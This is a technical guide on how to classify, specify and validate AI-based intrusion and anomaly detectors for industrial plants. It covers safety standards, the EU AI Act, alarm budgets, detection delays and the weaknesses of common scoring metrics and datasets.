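IEC 61511 requires a company to assess the security risks to its safety instrumented system (SIS), and to analyse the effect of any change to the SIS before making it. A security tool that connects to the SIS network needs this analysis even if the vendor describes the connection as read-only.

A tool can also become safety-related because people rely on it. If a company's hazard analysis lists an overflow risk as acceptable because "the detector will warn the operator", that warning is one of the plant's layers of protection. IEC 61511 lets a company claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for a layer in the ordinary control system. Any greater reduction has to come from a safety function that meets the standard.

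### What the standards offer on AI

Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software and grades techniques for each SIL. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the 2010 edition is neutral on AI at SIL 1 and does not recommend it at higher levels. A developer can still use AI above SIL 1, but has to give reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor.

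The entry is also narrower than the summary suggests, since it concerns AI that corrects faults and gives no method for checking a model that learns from data. Analog Devices points to a more permissive clause in Part 7, under which AI may support supervisory actions "in diverse channels of a system", meaning parallel channels with different designs. KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, was more critical in 2022. Its *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* found no usable information on AI in IEC 61508 and no plans to add any in the revision then under way. An assessor who receives a learned model for a SIL 2 function therefore has little to judge it by and may well refuse it.

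ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, fills part of the gap. It describes risk factors and methods for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and for AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It also grades each use by how directly the AI can affect safety. Level A is AI inside the safety system, and level B is AI that only helps to develop it. Level C is AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for instance by making the SIS act more often. At level D, segregation and limits on the AI's behaviour prevent any effect. Most security tools should be at C or D, depending largely on the company's design choices.

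TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements for a product to meet. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part in May 2024. The *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, describes a second part with guidance, and a third part will contain examples. According to ISO/IEC, the third part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. BSI adds that the scope includes how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system, a topic that TR 5469's readers in plant security will want covered. If a vendor claims conformity with TS 22440, the buyer should ask which part and which draft the claim refers to.

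### IEC 62443-3-3 and essential functions

A tool that is not safety-related still must not interfere with the plant's essential functions. The 2013 edition of IEC 62443-3-3, the part of the main industrial security standard that covers whole systems, provides that security measures "shall not adversely affect essential functions" of a high-availability control system unless a risk assessment supports it.

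Under the exception, a company may, after a risk assessment, accept a security measure that halts production, but not one that removes protection and so endangers health, safety or the environment.

The standard adds several constraints that are useful when reviewing a tool that acts:

- Access controls must not lock out an account that an essential function needs, even temporarily.
- Checks on a user's identity or permissions must not prevent a safety function from starting.
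- Essential functions must continue if the protection at a network boundary fails closed, which means that it stops all traffic.
- A flood of traffic on the control network must not stop the safety functions from acting.

The tool that drops unusual pump commands would violate the first of these constraints if it could disable the account of the operator on shift. An approver can test each constraint on a spare system, and a failure is good grounds for rejecting the tool, whatever its detection rate.

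### The EU AI Act's category for critical infrastructure

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. Their providers must run a risk management system, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, and build in human oversight, as Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* summarises. A system can become high-risk through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, or Annex I, a list of product safety laws.

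Point 2 of Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not list rail or chemicals. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or people's health and safety. The recital excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity.

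The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) narrows point 2 in two ways. First, the AI must itself perform a protective function. The draft lists six:

- detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm
- detecting maintenance needs that would lead to harm if nobody dealt with them
- preventing harm, for instance by keeping equipment from starting
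- controlling or limiting harm
- mitigating its consequences, for instance by triggering a safe stop
- supervising another system that performs a safety function

Second, the company that uses the AI must be a critical entity, meaning that its government has identified it as one under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same pressure monitor could therefore be high-risk in a city's water company but not in a small town's. A vendor may not know whether its customer is a critical entity, because the company does not have to disclose its status. The European Commission suggests that critical entities write the high-risk requirements into their purchasing documents.

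The Commission puts one of the draft's examples, a tool that closely matches the network detectors in this field, outside the category. The tool monitors traffic on an energy grid's communication networks, alerts security staff to unusual patterns, and runs independently of the OT that controls the grid.

Process detectors are harder to classify. The draft treats a system that finds anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown, but not if it finds them for an operator to check, because it then only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". Many products would fit both descriptions. The distinction probably depends on whether the output affects a critical function and whether other safeguards would still work without it, but the draft leaves this unclear. Elsewhere it states that human involvement does not change whether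 a system's purpose falls under Annex III. A vendor should therefore not rely on the argument that "an operator always decides" to keep a process detector out of Annex III.

The Act also exempts systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. In its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to help little here, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than that.

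### A tool that also trips equipment

Suppose a water company buys a tool that looks for intruders on the control network. When the tool detects tampering with a pump's set point, it opens the pump's motor starter. The vendor sells it as a cybersecurity product.

The word "solely" makes that label hard to defend, because stopping a pump to prevent a flood looks like the safe stop in the European Commission's list. Dividing the product in two would not help much, because the Commission treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose is high-risk. The company should therefore assess a learned detector and a learned trip function together if they work together.

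A tool that trips equipment to prevent physical damage should be treated as a safety component until the Commission explains how two passages in the draft fit together. The first excludes components designed solely to prevent "any damages caused by third parties", and the vendor can argue that this covers its tool because an attacker is a third party. The second lists cameras, radar and drone controls that protect a site's perimeter as high-risk examples for electricity, and those also guard against outsiders. If the perimeter example is right, the exclusion can hardly cover every deliberate attack.

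The classification is less clear for a tool that blocks commands than for one that trips equipment. The Commission does not count a honeypot, a decoy that attracts attackers, as high-risk, even though it neutralises threats in real time, so taking action is not enough to make a cybersecurity tool high-risk. But a tool that drops pump commands changes what the pump does. Its provider could describe its purpose in the manual as keeping intruders off the network or as preventing an overflow, and the classification might depend on that description, even though the tool would behave the same way in both cases.

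According to the draft, assessors should also consider whether a redundant system directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. A float switch that stops the pump without relying on the tool would therefore weigh against high-risk status, although the Commission does not say how much.

The buyer can also change the classification. A buyer that connects the alert output of an ordinary network monitor to a trip relay gives the product a new purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, a buyer that makes a system high-risk in this way takes on the provider's duties, which a water company, for example, may be poorly equipped to meet.

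The legal test can also miss a hazard. A purely defensive tool in the command path could flood a room by blocking an operator's stop command, yet it may remain outside point 2 because of its purpose. An approver should record the legal and engineering results separately, and never use the legal result as evidence for the engineering one.

### The product route, dates and status

Under the Annex I route, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the listed laws, or a safety component of such a product, and if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, distinguishes systems meant to protect people from systems whose failure would endanger them, and either can qualify. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) gives vehicle lane assistance as an example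 of the second kind. The Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) notes that the guidance on this route names AI for cybersecurity as potentially in scope. A security tool that falls outside point 2 may therefore still be high-risk as part of a regulated product.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component, as Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* notes, so older legal advice on this point needs checking.

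According to McCann FitzGerald, Annex III systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A company could install a monitor in early 2027 without taking on any high-risk duties, but adding an automatic trip in 2029 would probably count as a significant change.

The guidelines are still a draft. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and extended the consultation to 23 July, and European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* still described them as a draft in September. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that they will not be binding even after adoption, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A company that relies on one of the examples should record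 which version it used.

### Rules and guidance in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal category. Its most relevant binding rule is CIP-015-1, a reliability standard for the power grid that requires monitoring but does not classify the tool used. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) wrote the standard, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved it in June 2025. Covered companies must collect data on traffic inside their protected networks, detect anomalous activity and evaluate it. They must also keep the relevant data and protect it from tampering. These duties begin in October 2028 for the main control centres and October 2030 for other covered sites, including some substations.

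A company can comply with CIP-015-1 by using a passive monitor with simple rules. The standard does not require a tool to use machine learning or to block anything.

CISA's joint guidance of December 2025 covers AI in OT more directly, but it is voluntary. The eight co-authors are the US National Security Agency's AI Security Center, the FBI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It rests on four principles:

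1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and how vendors should develop it securely.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task, and what it means for plant data, vendors and integration.
3. Set up governance and assurance, including testing in stages before live use.
4. Build in oversight and failsafe practices.

CISA thanks BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks, Palo Alto Networks and Australian infrastructure organisations for contributing to the guidance. Five of the six named companies sell security products, which is a reason to read it with some care, but it does not read like a sales document. One of its main recommendations, as summarised by NSA (2025), is to use AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

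CISA's guidance does not define safety classes. An approver can use it as a list of questions, but a vendor's claim to be "compliant" with it does not satisfy any legal requirement. Its definition of AI is very broad and includes ladder logic, the ordinary programming of many PLCs, and some safety instrumented systems as forms of AI that do not learn. The guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and agents, and a company's policy should be just as explicit about which systems it covers.

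NIST is preparing more specific guidance. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for critical infrastructure, which would help companies choose risk management practices and state their requirements to suppliers. Its first example is an AI agent that responds to cyber incidents by itself, within tested and verified guardrails. The note also calls for predictable behaviour and fail-safe operation, but it sets no thresholds for either. Two months after the note's release in April 2026, its web page offered the note and an invitation to join the discussion but no draft of the profile, so a company buying a tool now should not wait for it.

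### Rail standards

Rail has its own safety standards, and CLC/TS 50701 connects them with security. CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, published this technical specification in 2021 and revised it in 2023. It applies the IEC 62443 series to railways and fits the security work into the life cycle that rail engineers follow for safety and reliability. The security team documents its conclusions in a cybersecurity case, which the safety team can cite in its safety case. This helps because security software needs frequent updates and repeating a signalling system's safety approval can take a long time.

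IEC 63452 is the project to turn this approach into an international standard. A contract that cites either document should name the edition or draft, since a supplier may have worked to an earlier one.

### Three tools classified

The results below assume a European site, except where they mention NERC.

| Tool | Engineering result | EU AI Act result | Sector rule to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive monitor in a substation | Not safety-related | Outside Annex III if solely for cybersecurity | NERC CIP-015-1, for a US site |
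| Advisory process detector in a chemical plant | Safety-related if the plant relies on its advice | Outside Annex III; Annex I possible | IEC 61511 |
| Tool that blocks commands in a rail control network | Safety-related unless urgent commands bypass it | Outside Annex III; Annex I possible, mostly through rail law | CLC/TS 50701 |

The substation monitor reads a copy of the traffic between the control centre and the protection relays, which open circuit breakers when they detect a fault. It sends alerts to a security analyst through a one-way gateway. No failure of the tool can delay a relay's signal, and nobody relies on its alerts to prevent an electrical accident. Under TR 5469 it belongs at level D. The company needs to prove the segregation but does not need a SIL for the model.

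The sales literature could still affect the tool's classification, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's material, including its advertising. If the brochure also advertises advice on when to shut down part of the grid, the product starts to resemble the Commission's high-risk example. The company should ask the vendor to remove or disable that feature, or accept the higher classification.

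The chemical plant's advisory detector reads temperatures and pressures from the data historian and looks for signs of falsified readings. It advises the operator to check a sensor, reduce the feed or shut down a reactor. Whether it is safety-related depends on the plant's risk calculation.

Suppose the company needs to reduce the risk of overpressure in the reactor by a factor of 500, and the SIS reduces it by a factor of 250. Somebody proposes relying on the detector for the remaining factor of 2, arguing that an operator who follows its advice would prevent at least half of the remaining accidents. The proposal looks modest because a factor of 2 is below the limit of 10.

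Relying on the detector for the missing risk reduction would make the detector, its data connection and the operator's response part of the plant's protection. The company would have to show that they work at least half the times the safety instrumented system (SIS) fails, and that they don't depend on the same sensors as the SIS. Records of normal operation contain hardly any such failures. Improving the SIS or adding a relief valve is a better way to get the missing risk reduction. The detector can then remain an extra aid. It would be at level C because bad advice could still lead to unnecessary shutdowns or restarts.

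Point 2 of Annex III does not cover chemicals, so the tool is outside that category even if the company relies on it. Annex I could still cover the tool if a manufacturer builds it into, for instance, pressure equipment that needs a third-party assessment. Of the three cases, this is the clearest one in which the legal requirements are less demanding than the engineering requirements.

The rail blocking tool sits between the control centre and the interlocking, the system that prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes. It drops commands that its model classifies as suspicious. If it wrongly drops a request to set a route, a train waits. The interlocking would reject an unsafe route anyway, so letting a bad request through is less serious than it sounds.

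Other commands protect people, such as an order to set signals to danger or to close a track where staff are working. A train at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in five seconds, so even a short delay to an emergency command could matter. If the tool can hold or drop such a command, the railway should treat the tool as safety-related and assess it with the signalling system. The railway should also consider what happens when the tool blocks all network traffic. Signalling equipment generally stops trains when it loses contact, which is safe at first, but passengers who leave a stranded train may walk onto the track.

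The railway could lower the classification by sending the protective commands over a separate path that the tool cannot reach. It would then have to show that blocking or delaying any remaining command would only make a train late.

The AI Act's road traffic category does not cover railways, but the European Commission lists rail systems among the products that Annex I can cover. The tool could qualify as high-risk under that annex because its failure could endanger people, provided that the signalling product needs a third-party assessment. Even then, most of the Act's high-risk duties would not apply to it directly. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that rail is in a part of Annex I where the EU relies on sector legislation to introduce the AI requirements. The railway therefore needs to follow changes in rail law as well as the August 2028 date, and its signalling assessor will probably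 want evidence about the tool long before then.

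## Setting limits for false alarms and detection delay

Once the company knows how the tool could do harm and how it is classified, it has to decide how well the tool must perform. It should write down the limits before any vendor presents results, because a limit chosen afterwards tends to be one the favoured product already meets. The first limit is the alarm budget, the number of false alarms the site has decided it can handle. The second is the longest acceptable delay between the start of an attack and the alarm.

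### From the sampling rate to alarms per day

Vendors usually quote a false-positive rate, the share of normal observations that the tool flags. Multiplying this rate by the number of decisions the tool makes each day gives the number of false alarms staff can expect daily. Blakely worked with one decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. At that pace, a rate of 0.1% gives about 3 false alarms a day and a rate of 1% gives about 29. He chose 0.1% as his main test point before seeing any results, but let each site decide how many alarms it could tolerate.

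A buyer should work out the highest acceptable false-alarm rate from the time available to check alarms. Suppose a security analyst has an hour a day and needs 20 minutes per alarm, so can check 3 a day. A tool that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so its rate can be at most 3 divided by 2,880, or about 0.1%. For a tool that decides every second, the limit is 0.0035%. At 0.1%, that tool would produce about 86 false alarms a day. Alarms also add up across detectors, so fifty pumping stations, each with its own model deciding every 30 seconds at a 0.1% rate, would produce 144 false alarms a day.

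Some detectors score a whole window of readings instead of each sample. One of Blakely's neural networks gives about one score for every 20 samples, so at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it would raise roughly one false alarm a week. It would also reach a decision only about every ten minutes. A contract should therefore state the false-alarm budget as alarms per day for the whole installation and let the vendor work out the rate per score.

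### How many of the alarms would be real

Suppose the water works suffers one attack a year, lasting an hour, which is 120 samples. Suppose also that the tool flags 50% of attack samples (its per-sample true-positive rate) and 0.1% of normal samples (its false-positive rate). Of these assumptions, the attack rate is the hardest to defend.

The tool makes 1,051,200 decisions a year. It flags 60 of the 120 attack samples and about 1,051 of the normal ones, so 60 of its 1,111 flags, or 5.4%, are correct. In general, if *p* is the share of samples that belong to an attack, *T* the true-positive rate and *F* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*). Changing one input at a time shows which ones affect this share most.

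| Change to the assumptions | Real flags a year | False flags a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 1,051 | 5.4% |
| False-positive rate of 1% | 60 | 10,511 | 0.6% |
| False-positive rate of 0.01% | 60 | 105 | 36% |
| True-positive rate of 100% | 120 | 1,051 | 10% |
| One attack in ten years | 6 | 1,051 | 0.6% |

A tenfold cut in false alarms raises the share of alarms that are real almost sevenfold, while perfect detection does not even double it. Axelsson made this argument about office computers in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* in 2000. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the quality of the detector and forget how rare intrusions are. He imagined a site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, only about 2% of its alarms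 are real at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, and the rate must fall to 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of them to be real.

Axelsson also asked how many false alarms people will tolerate. Research on operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested to him that most would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He found no such experiments in computer security, so 50% is a rough guide, but 5.4% is far below it.

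A tool can still be useful when few of its alarms are real attacks, because the analyst may be willing to check 1,051 false alarms to find one attack. At 20 minutes each, the checks would take about 350 hours a year. It is harder to decide whether a tool should act on such an alarm automatically.

Grouping flags into incidents can lower the share of alarms that are real. If the tool merges flags that occur close together, the 60 real flags become a single incident. If the false flags come in bursts of five, they become about 210 incidents. The analyst has far fewer alarms to open, but only 1 in 211 is now real, or 0.5%. The share falls because an attack produces many more flags close together than a false alarm does.

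A stricter rule raises an incident only after two flags in a row. If false flags were independent, two in a row would occur only about once a year, and roughly half of all incidents would be real. But false flags are seldom independent. A worn valve or an unusual pump start can make a detector flag every sample for ten minutes, and the rule would not filter out these runs of flags. The actual result probably lies between these extremes, and only a trial on the plant's own data can show where.

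*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every signal is expensive and that ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes a similar compromise, using "waiting-time policies" to decide when to respond. However, any waiting adds to the detection delay.

### Who receives the alarms

Control rooms already have limits for alarms from the process. The best-known are in EEMUA 191 (a guide by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association), the US standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. Drawing on all three, IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives a target of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator console when the plant is stable, and rates more than two in that time as poor. The reasoning is that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem,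 correct it and see the process respond. During an upset, the target is at most ten alarms in any ten minutes.

One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering gives 12 an hour, or 288 a day, as the most an operator can manage over a long period. It adds that such figures are based largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees.

| False alarms a day from the tool | Share of the 144-a-day target |
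|---|---|
| 3 | 2% |
| 29 | 20% |
| 860, from a tool that decides every second and has a false-positive rate of 1% | Almost 600% |

Even three alarms a day may be too many, because the target covers every alarm on the console and process alarms may already reach it. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) surveyed 37 consoles in refining and petrochemicals and found that only about a third met the target. The survey is old, so a company should count its own alarms before assuming there is room for more.

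An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show whether alarms come in bursts. A detector that mistakes a plant upset for an attack will raise its alarms when the operator has least time for them, and when even one irrelevant message is a burden. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites an incident after which investigators at the oil company Esso counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute.

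A simpler reason to keep most security alarms off the operator's screen is that, in alarm management, an alarm means a problem that requires the operator to act. "Unusual relationship between pump power and flow" gives the operator nothing definite to do. The table of contents in the current edition of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) lists alerts, events and prompts separately from alarms, and most of a detector's output fits better under alerts. These should go to a security analyst, who can check the network logs and phone the control room if something seems wrong. At night that may mean an on-call rota or an outside monitoring service, and the limit on false alarms has to suit whoever is on duty.

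The operator should receive only messages that have a written response, such as "tank level disagrees with second sensor: check camera". *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the UK safety regulator HSE, treats a message as a "highly managed alarm" if the company relies on the operator's response to reduce the risk of a major accident. Such an alarm needs more documentation, training and testing than an ordinary one.

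Too many security alarms can also undermine safety protection. Some SIL calculations assume that an operator will respond to a process alarm. Digital Refining's *Demystifying Alarm Management Standards*, a vendor's white paper, warns that some plants overestimate the chance that this response will succeed, especially when their alarm rates exceed the manageable maximum. A new detector that pushes a console's alarm rate over that maximum could therefore invalidate an existing SIL calculation.

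### How much time the plant leaves

The process safety time limits the detection delay. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, following IEC 61508, measures it from the failure to the hazardous event. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) instead measures it from the alarm setting, dividing the difference between the hazardous value and the alarm setting by the rate at which the process variable changes.

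The time available depends on when timing starts. For the tank in the earlier examples, 300 millimetres below overflowing, the first method gives 30 minutes. The second gives 20 if the high-level alarm is set 200 millimetres below the overflow. For an attack, timing should start when the attacker's change takes effect, because a learned detector does not raise its alarm at a fixed water level. Engineers disagree about the term. A member of the IEC 61511 committee said on Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025) that people often use it wrongly, and that the committee was drafting a separate term, "maximum equipment response time". A contract should therefore define exactly when timing starts and stops.

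Detecting the attack is only the first part of the response. Akintoye and Harrow divide an operator's task into detecting, understanding, deciding and acting, and the operator has to finish all four before the process safety time runs out. They cite the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191, which gives 20 to 30 minutes as the minimum time for an operator to respond to a safety alarm. They simulated three faults on a distillation column in a chemical plant, and in each the available time was well below that minimum, so the alarm could not count as a layer of protection.

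The timeline below assumes that a technician is on site. It allows 20 minutes for the human response and keeps 5 minutes in reserve, which leaves 5 for detection.

| Minutes | What happens | Water below the overflow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The attacker freezes the level reading, so the pump keeps running | 300 mm |
| 5 | Latest acceptable time for the alarm | 250 mm |
| 13 | The analyst has checked a camera and phones the control room | 170 mm |
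| 17 | The operator decides to stop the pump, but the remote command fails | 130 mm |
| 25 | The technician switches the pump off at its motor starter | 50 mm |
| 30 | The tank would have overflowed | 0 mm |

If the technician is 20 minutes away, as in the earlier night-time example, the pump stops at minute 37 and the room floods. Even an instant alarm would save only 5 minutes, so the company cannot rely on the detector for that shift and needs the float switch.

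The 5-minute limit also restricts how long the tool can wait for more evidence. Suppose, generously, that it has a 50% chance of flagging each attack sample, independently of the others.

| Flags in a row needed for an alarm | Average delay | Chance of an alarm within 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 99.9% |
| 2 | 3 minutes | 86% |
| 3 | 7 minutes | 51% |

Requiring two flagged windows in a row before raising an alarm may be a reasonable compromise for this tank. Requiring three would exceed the limit on detection delay about half the time, however well it suppressed false alarms. A tool that scores a window every ten minutes could exceed the limit even without such a rule.

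### Why the usual scores cannot serve as limits

Product literature and research papers usually report accuracy, F1 or the area under a curve instead of alarms per day or minutes of delay. A buyer should not accept any of those scores as proof that a tool meets its limits.

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, and it can be higher for a tool that never raises an alarm than for one that detects attacks. In the example year, a tool that never raised an alarm would be wrong only about the 120 attack samples, giving an accuracy of 99.99%. The tool that flags half the attack samples makes 1,111 mistakes and has an accuracy of 99.89%.

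The F1 score penalises missed attacks, but it depends on how common attacks are in the test data. If attacks make up 10% of the samples, the tool with a 50% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate scores 0.66. Over the year at the water works, the same tool with the same threshold scores 0.10. A published F1 score is therefore of little use for predicting how a tool will perform at a plant where attacks are rare. It also does not measure the number of alarms per day.

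The area under the curve (AUC) is measured on a graph of the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a random attack sample scores higher than a random normal one. Because it covers every threshold, it includes many that no control room could accept.

A buyer who compares detectors by AUC can choose the one that detects fewer attacks at the required false-positive limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1%. A detector that ranks every attack sample above 98% of normal samples but below the remaining 2% has an AUC of 0.98, yet it detects nothing at that limit because only normal samples score high enough. A second detector ranks half the attack samples above all normal samples and scores the rest no better than chance. Its AUC is only 0.75, but it detects half the attack samples at the same limit.

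Blakely therefore reports the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. He uses a threshold that someone could set, because interpolating between two points on the graph can describe a detector that does not exist. This is much closer to what an approver needs, but his figures are per sample, and he warns that they do not give the share of attacks detected.

Two tools with the same per-sample detection rate can perform very differently. Suppose a test includes ten one-hour attacks, each of which damages a tank within the first half hour. One tool flags every sample in five of the attacks and none in the other five. Another flags no samples in the first half hour of each attack and every sample after that. Both detect 50% of the attack samples, but the first tool misses five attacks, while the second detects all ten only after the tank is damaged.

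Counting detected attacks can also mislead, because a flag can coincide with an attack by chance. A tool that flags 1% of samples at random has a 70% chance of hitting an hour-long attack at least once. If it flags 0.1%, the chance falls to 11%, and the chance of a hit within the first 5 minutes is only 1%. A per-attack detection rate is therefore meaningful only with a tight limit on false alarms and a deadline for detection.

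### A specimen requirement

The requirement must also specify the plant's operating modes. In the data Blakely used from the real facility, 96.4% of the labelled segments were steady operation, and none were start-up or shutdown. A tool tested on such data could meet an average of 3 false alarms a day and still produce all 90 of the month's false alarms on the two days when the plant restarts. An hourly limit on false alarms guards against such bursts.

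For the water works, the text might read:

1. The tool shall send the security analyst no more than 90 false incidents in any 30 days, and no more than 3 in any hour, counted across the whole works. Flags less than 10 minutes apart form one incident. The tool shall send nothing to the operators' alarm list.
2. The tool shall raise an incident within 5 minutes of the first false reading or unauthorised command. A later incident counts as a miss.
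3. The tool shall meet the 5-minute limit in at least 9 out of 10 trials of each of these attacks: a frozen tank level, a replay of earlier level readings, a pump kept running after a stop command, and a set point raised in small steps. For the last attack, the clock starts when the set point passes 90%.
4. These limits apply in steady operation, filter cleaning, pump changeover and start-up. During planned maintenance only the alarm budget applies, and the tool shall show the analyst that its coverage is reduced.
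5. The supplier shall fix the threshold and the rule for grouping flags before the trial, and shall not change either during it.

The figure of 9 out of 10 is a judgement about how much the company relies on the tool, and a works with a reliable float switch might accept a lower one. Blakely set no pass mark for detection because he had already seen his results. A buyer can avoid that problem by writing a pass mark into the tender.

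Every product may well miss at least one limit. Replayed readings are a likely reason, since Blakely's detectors caught almost none of them at 0.1%. The company could then remove replay from the tool's list and install another level sensor that the attacker cannot reach through the same PLC. Raising the alarm budget until a product passes would be a mistake unless the analyst who must check the extra alarms agrees.

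## Validating detection before deployment

Once the limits are in the contract, the company has to find out whether the tool meets them. The company should test in stages, starting where a mistake would do little harm and moving to the live plant only after enough testing elsewhere. CISA recommends quick, simple tests on dedicated equipment first, then tests on more realistic systems that include real control hardware.

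The table below divides this advice into five stages. Shadow operation means running the tool on live data while it cannot act and nobody acts on its output.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | What sends the tool back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | False alarms and detection under past conditions | How the plant would respond to an attack | It exceeds the alarm budget or does no better than a simple method |
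| Simulator | Detection when controllers respond to false readings | False alarms caused by real noise and wear | It misses an attack on the required list |
| Hardware in the loop | Effects on real controllers, timing and urgent commands | False alarms over months | It blocks or delays a command that the plant needs |
| Shadow operation | False alarms in the live plant | Detection of real attacks, which are too rare | It exceeds the alarm budget in any operating mode |
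| Limited production | Whether staff can check alarms in time | The workload once every site has the tool | Staff miss the deadline or stop checking |

A tool that fails any stage should go back to the supplier and then start again with recorded data, because fixing one problem can cause another. For example, if the supplier raises the threshold to reduce false alarms in shadow operation, the tool may miss attacks it used to detect.

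### Results from public datasets

A vendor may offer scores on public datasets instead of testing its tool on the buyer's records. The best-known dataset comes from SWaT, the test plant in Singapore. Water Distribution (WADI) comes from a scaled-down distribution network that can take its water from SWaT. Hardware-in-the-loop Augmented ICS (HAI) comes from a testbed that combines boiler, turbine and water-treatment equipment with simulated power generation. The variables and attack shares below come from *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026).

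| Dataset | Variables | Attacks | Share of test data that is attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 51 | 36 | 12.1% |
| WADI | 123 | 16 | 5.8% |
| HAI | 86 | 50 | 4.0% |

Attacks are far too common in all three datasets to represent a real plant. At the water works in the earlier example, which has one hour-long attack a year, attacks make up about 0.01% of the samples. SWaT also has only 7 days of normal operation and WADI only 14, so neither can include a change of season or a yearly overhaul.

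The attacks cover a limited range as well. Kravchik and Shabtai, in *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019), explain that all 16 attacks on WADI aim to cut off the water supply to consumers' tanks. *SoK* (2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate industrial intrusion detectors, notes that in the most common version of SWaT, the attacker always sits between a PLC and the SCADA system and alters their messages. *Between Zeros and Ones* (2026) compares how the attacks in SWaT, WADI and HAI behave and argues that the single label "attack" hides how much they differ. A detector that catches every sudden jump but misses every slow drift could still have a respectable overall score.

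Datasets with the same name can also contain different data. Kravchik and Shabtai used a copy of WADI with 126 columns and 1.2 million training rows, while the copy in the table above has about 785,000. *Position* (2024) lists two more copies, in which attacks make up 9.45% and 5.31% of the test rows. Labels also vary, with some datasets labelling each network packet and process datasets labelling a stretch of time. If a tank needs an hour to return to its usual level after an attack, the dataset may label that hour normal, so a sensible alarm during it would count as false.

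Published scores often depend on a threshold that a company could not have chosen, because it has to set its threshold before an attack happens. *Position* reports the highest F1 score over all possible thresholds, which requires knowing where the attacks are. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, describes reporting this score as standard practice in the field.

Public data are still useful for checking that a vendor's software runs and that others can reproduce its scores, but results on public data should not count towards acceptance.

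### Crediting a whole attack for one flag

Many papers use a scoring rule called point adjustment, which counts every sample of an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) defends the rule because, in a real plant, whether the tool detects an anomaly matters far more than how often the score crosses the threshold. That is a fair point, but the rule can rank poor detectors above better ones.

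Take one day of readings, 2,880 samples, with a single attack lasting an hour, or 120 samples. Three detectors produce these results:

- The prompt detector flags everything after the first three minutes of the attack and raises 3 false flags.
- The late detector flags only the last ten minutes of the attack and raises no false flags.
- The random detector flags 1% of all samples by chance, which gives 1 flag during the attack and 28 outside it.

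| Detector | Ordinary F1 | F1 with point adjustment | Alarm within 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.99 | Yes |
| Late | 0.29 | 1.00 | No |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.90 | Unlikely |

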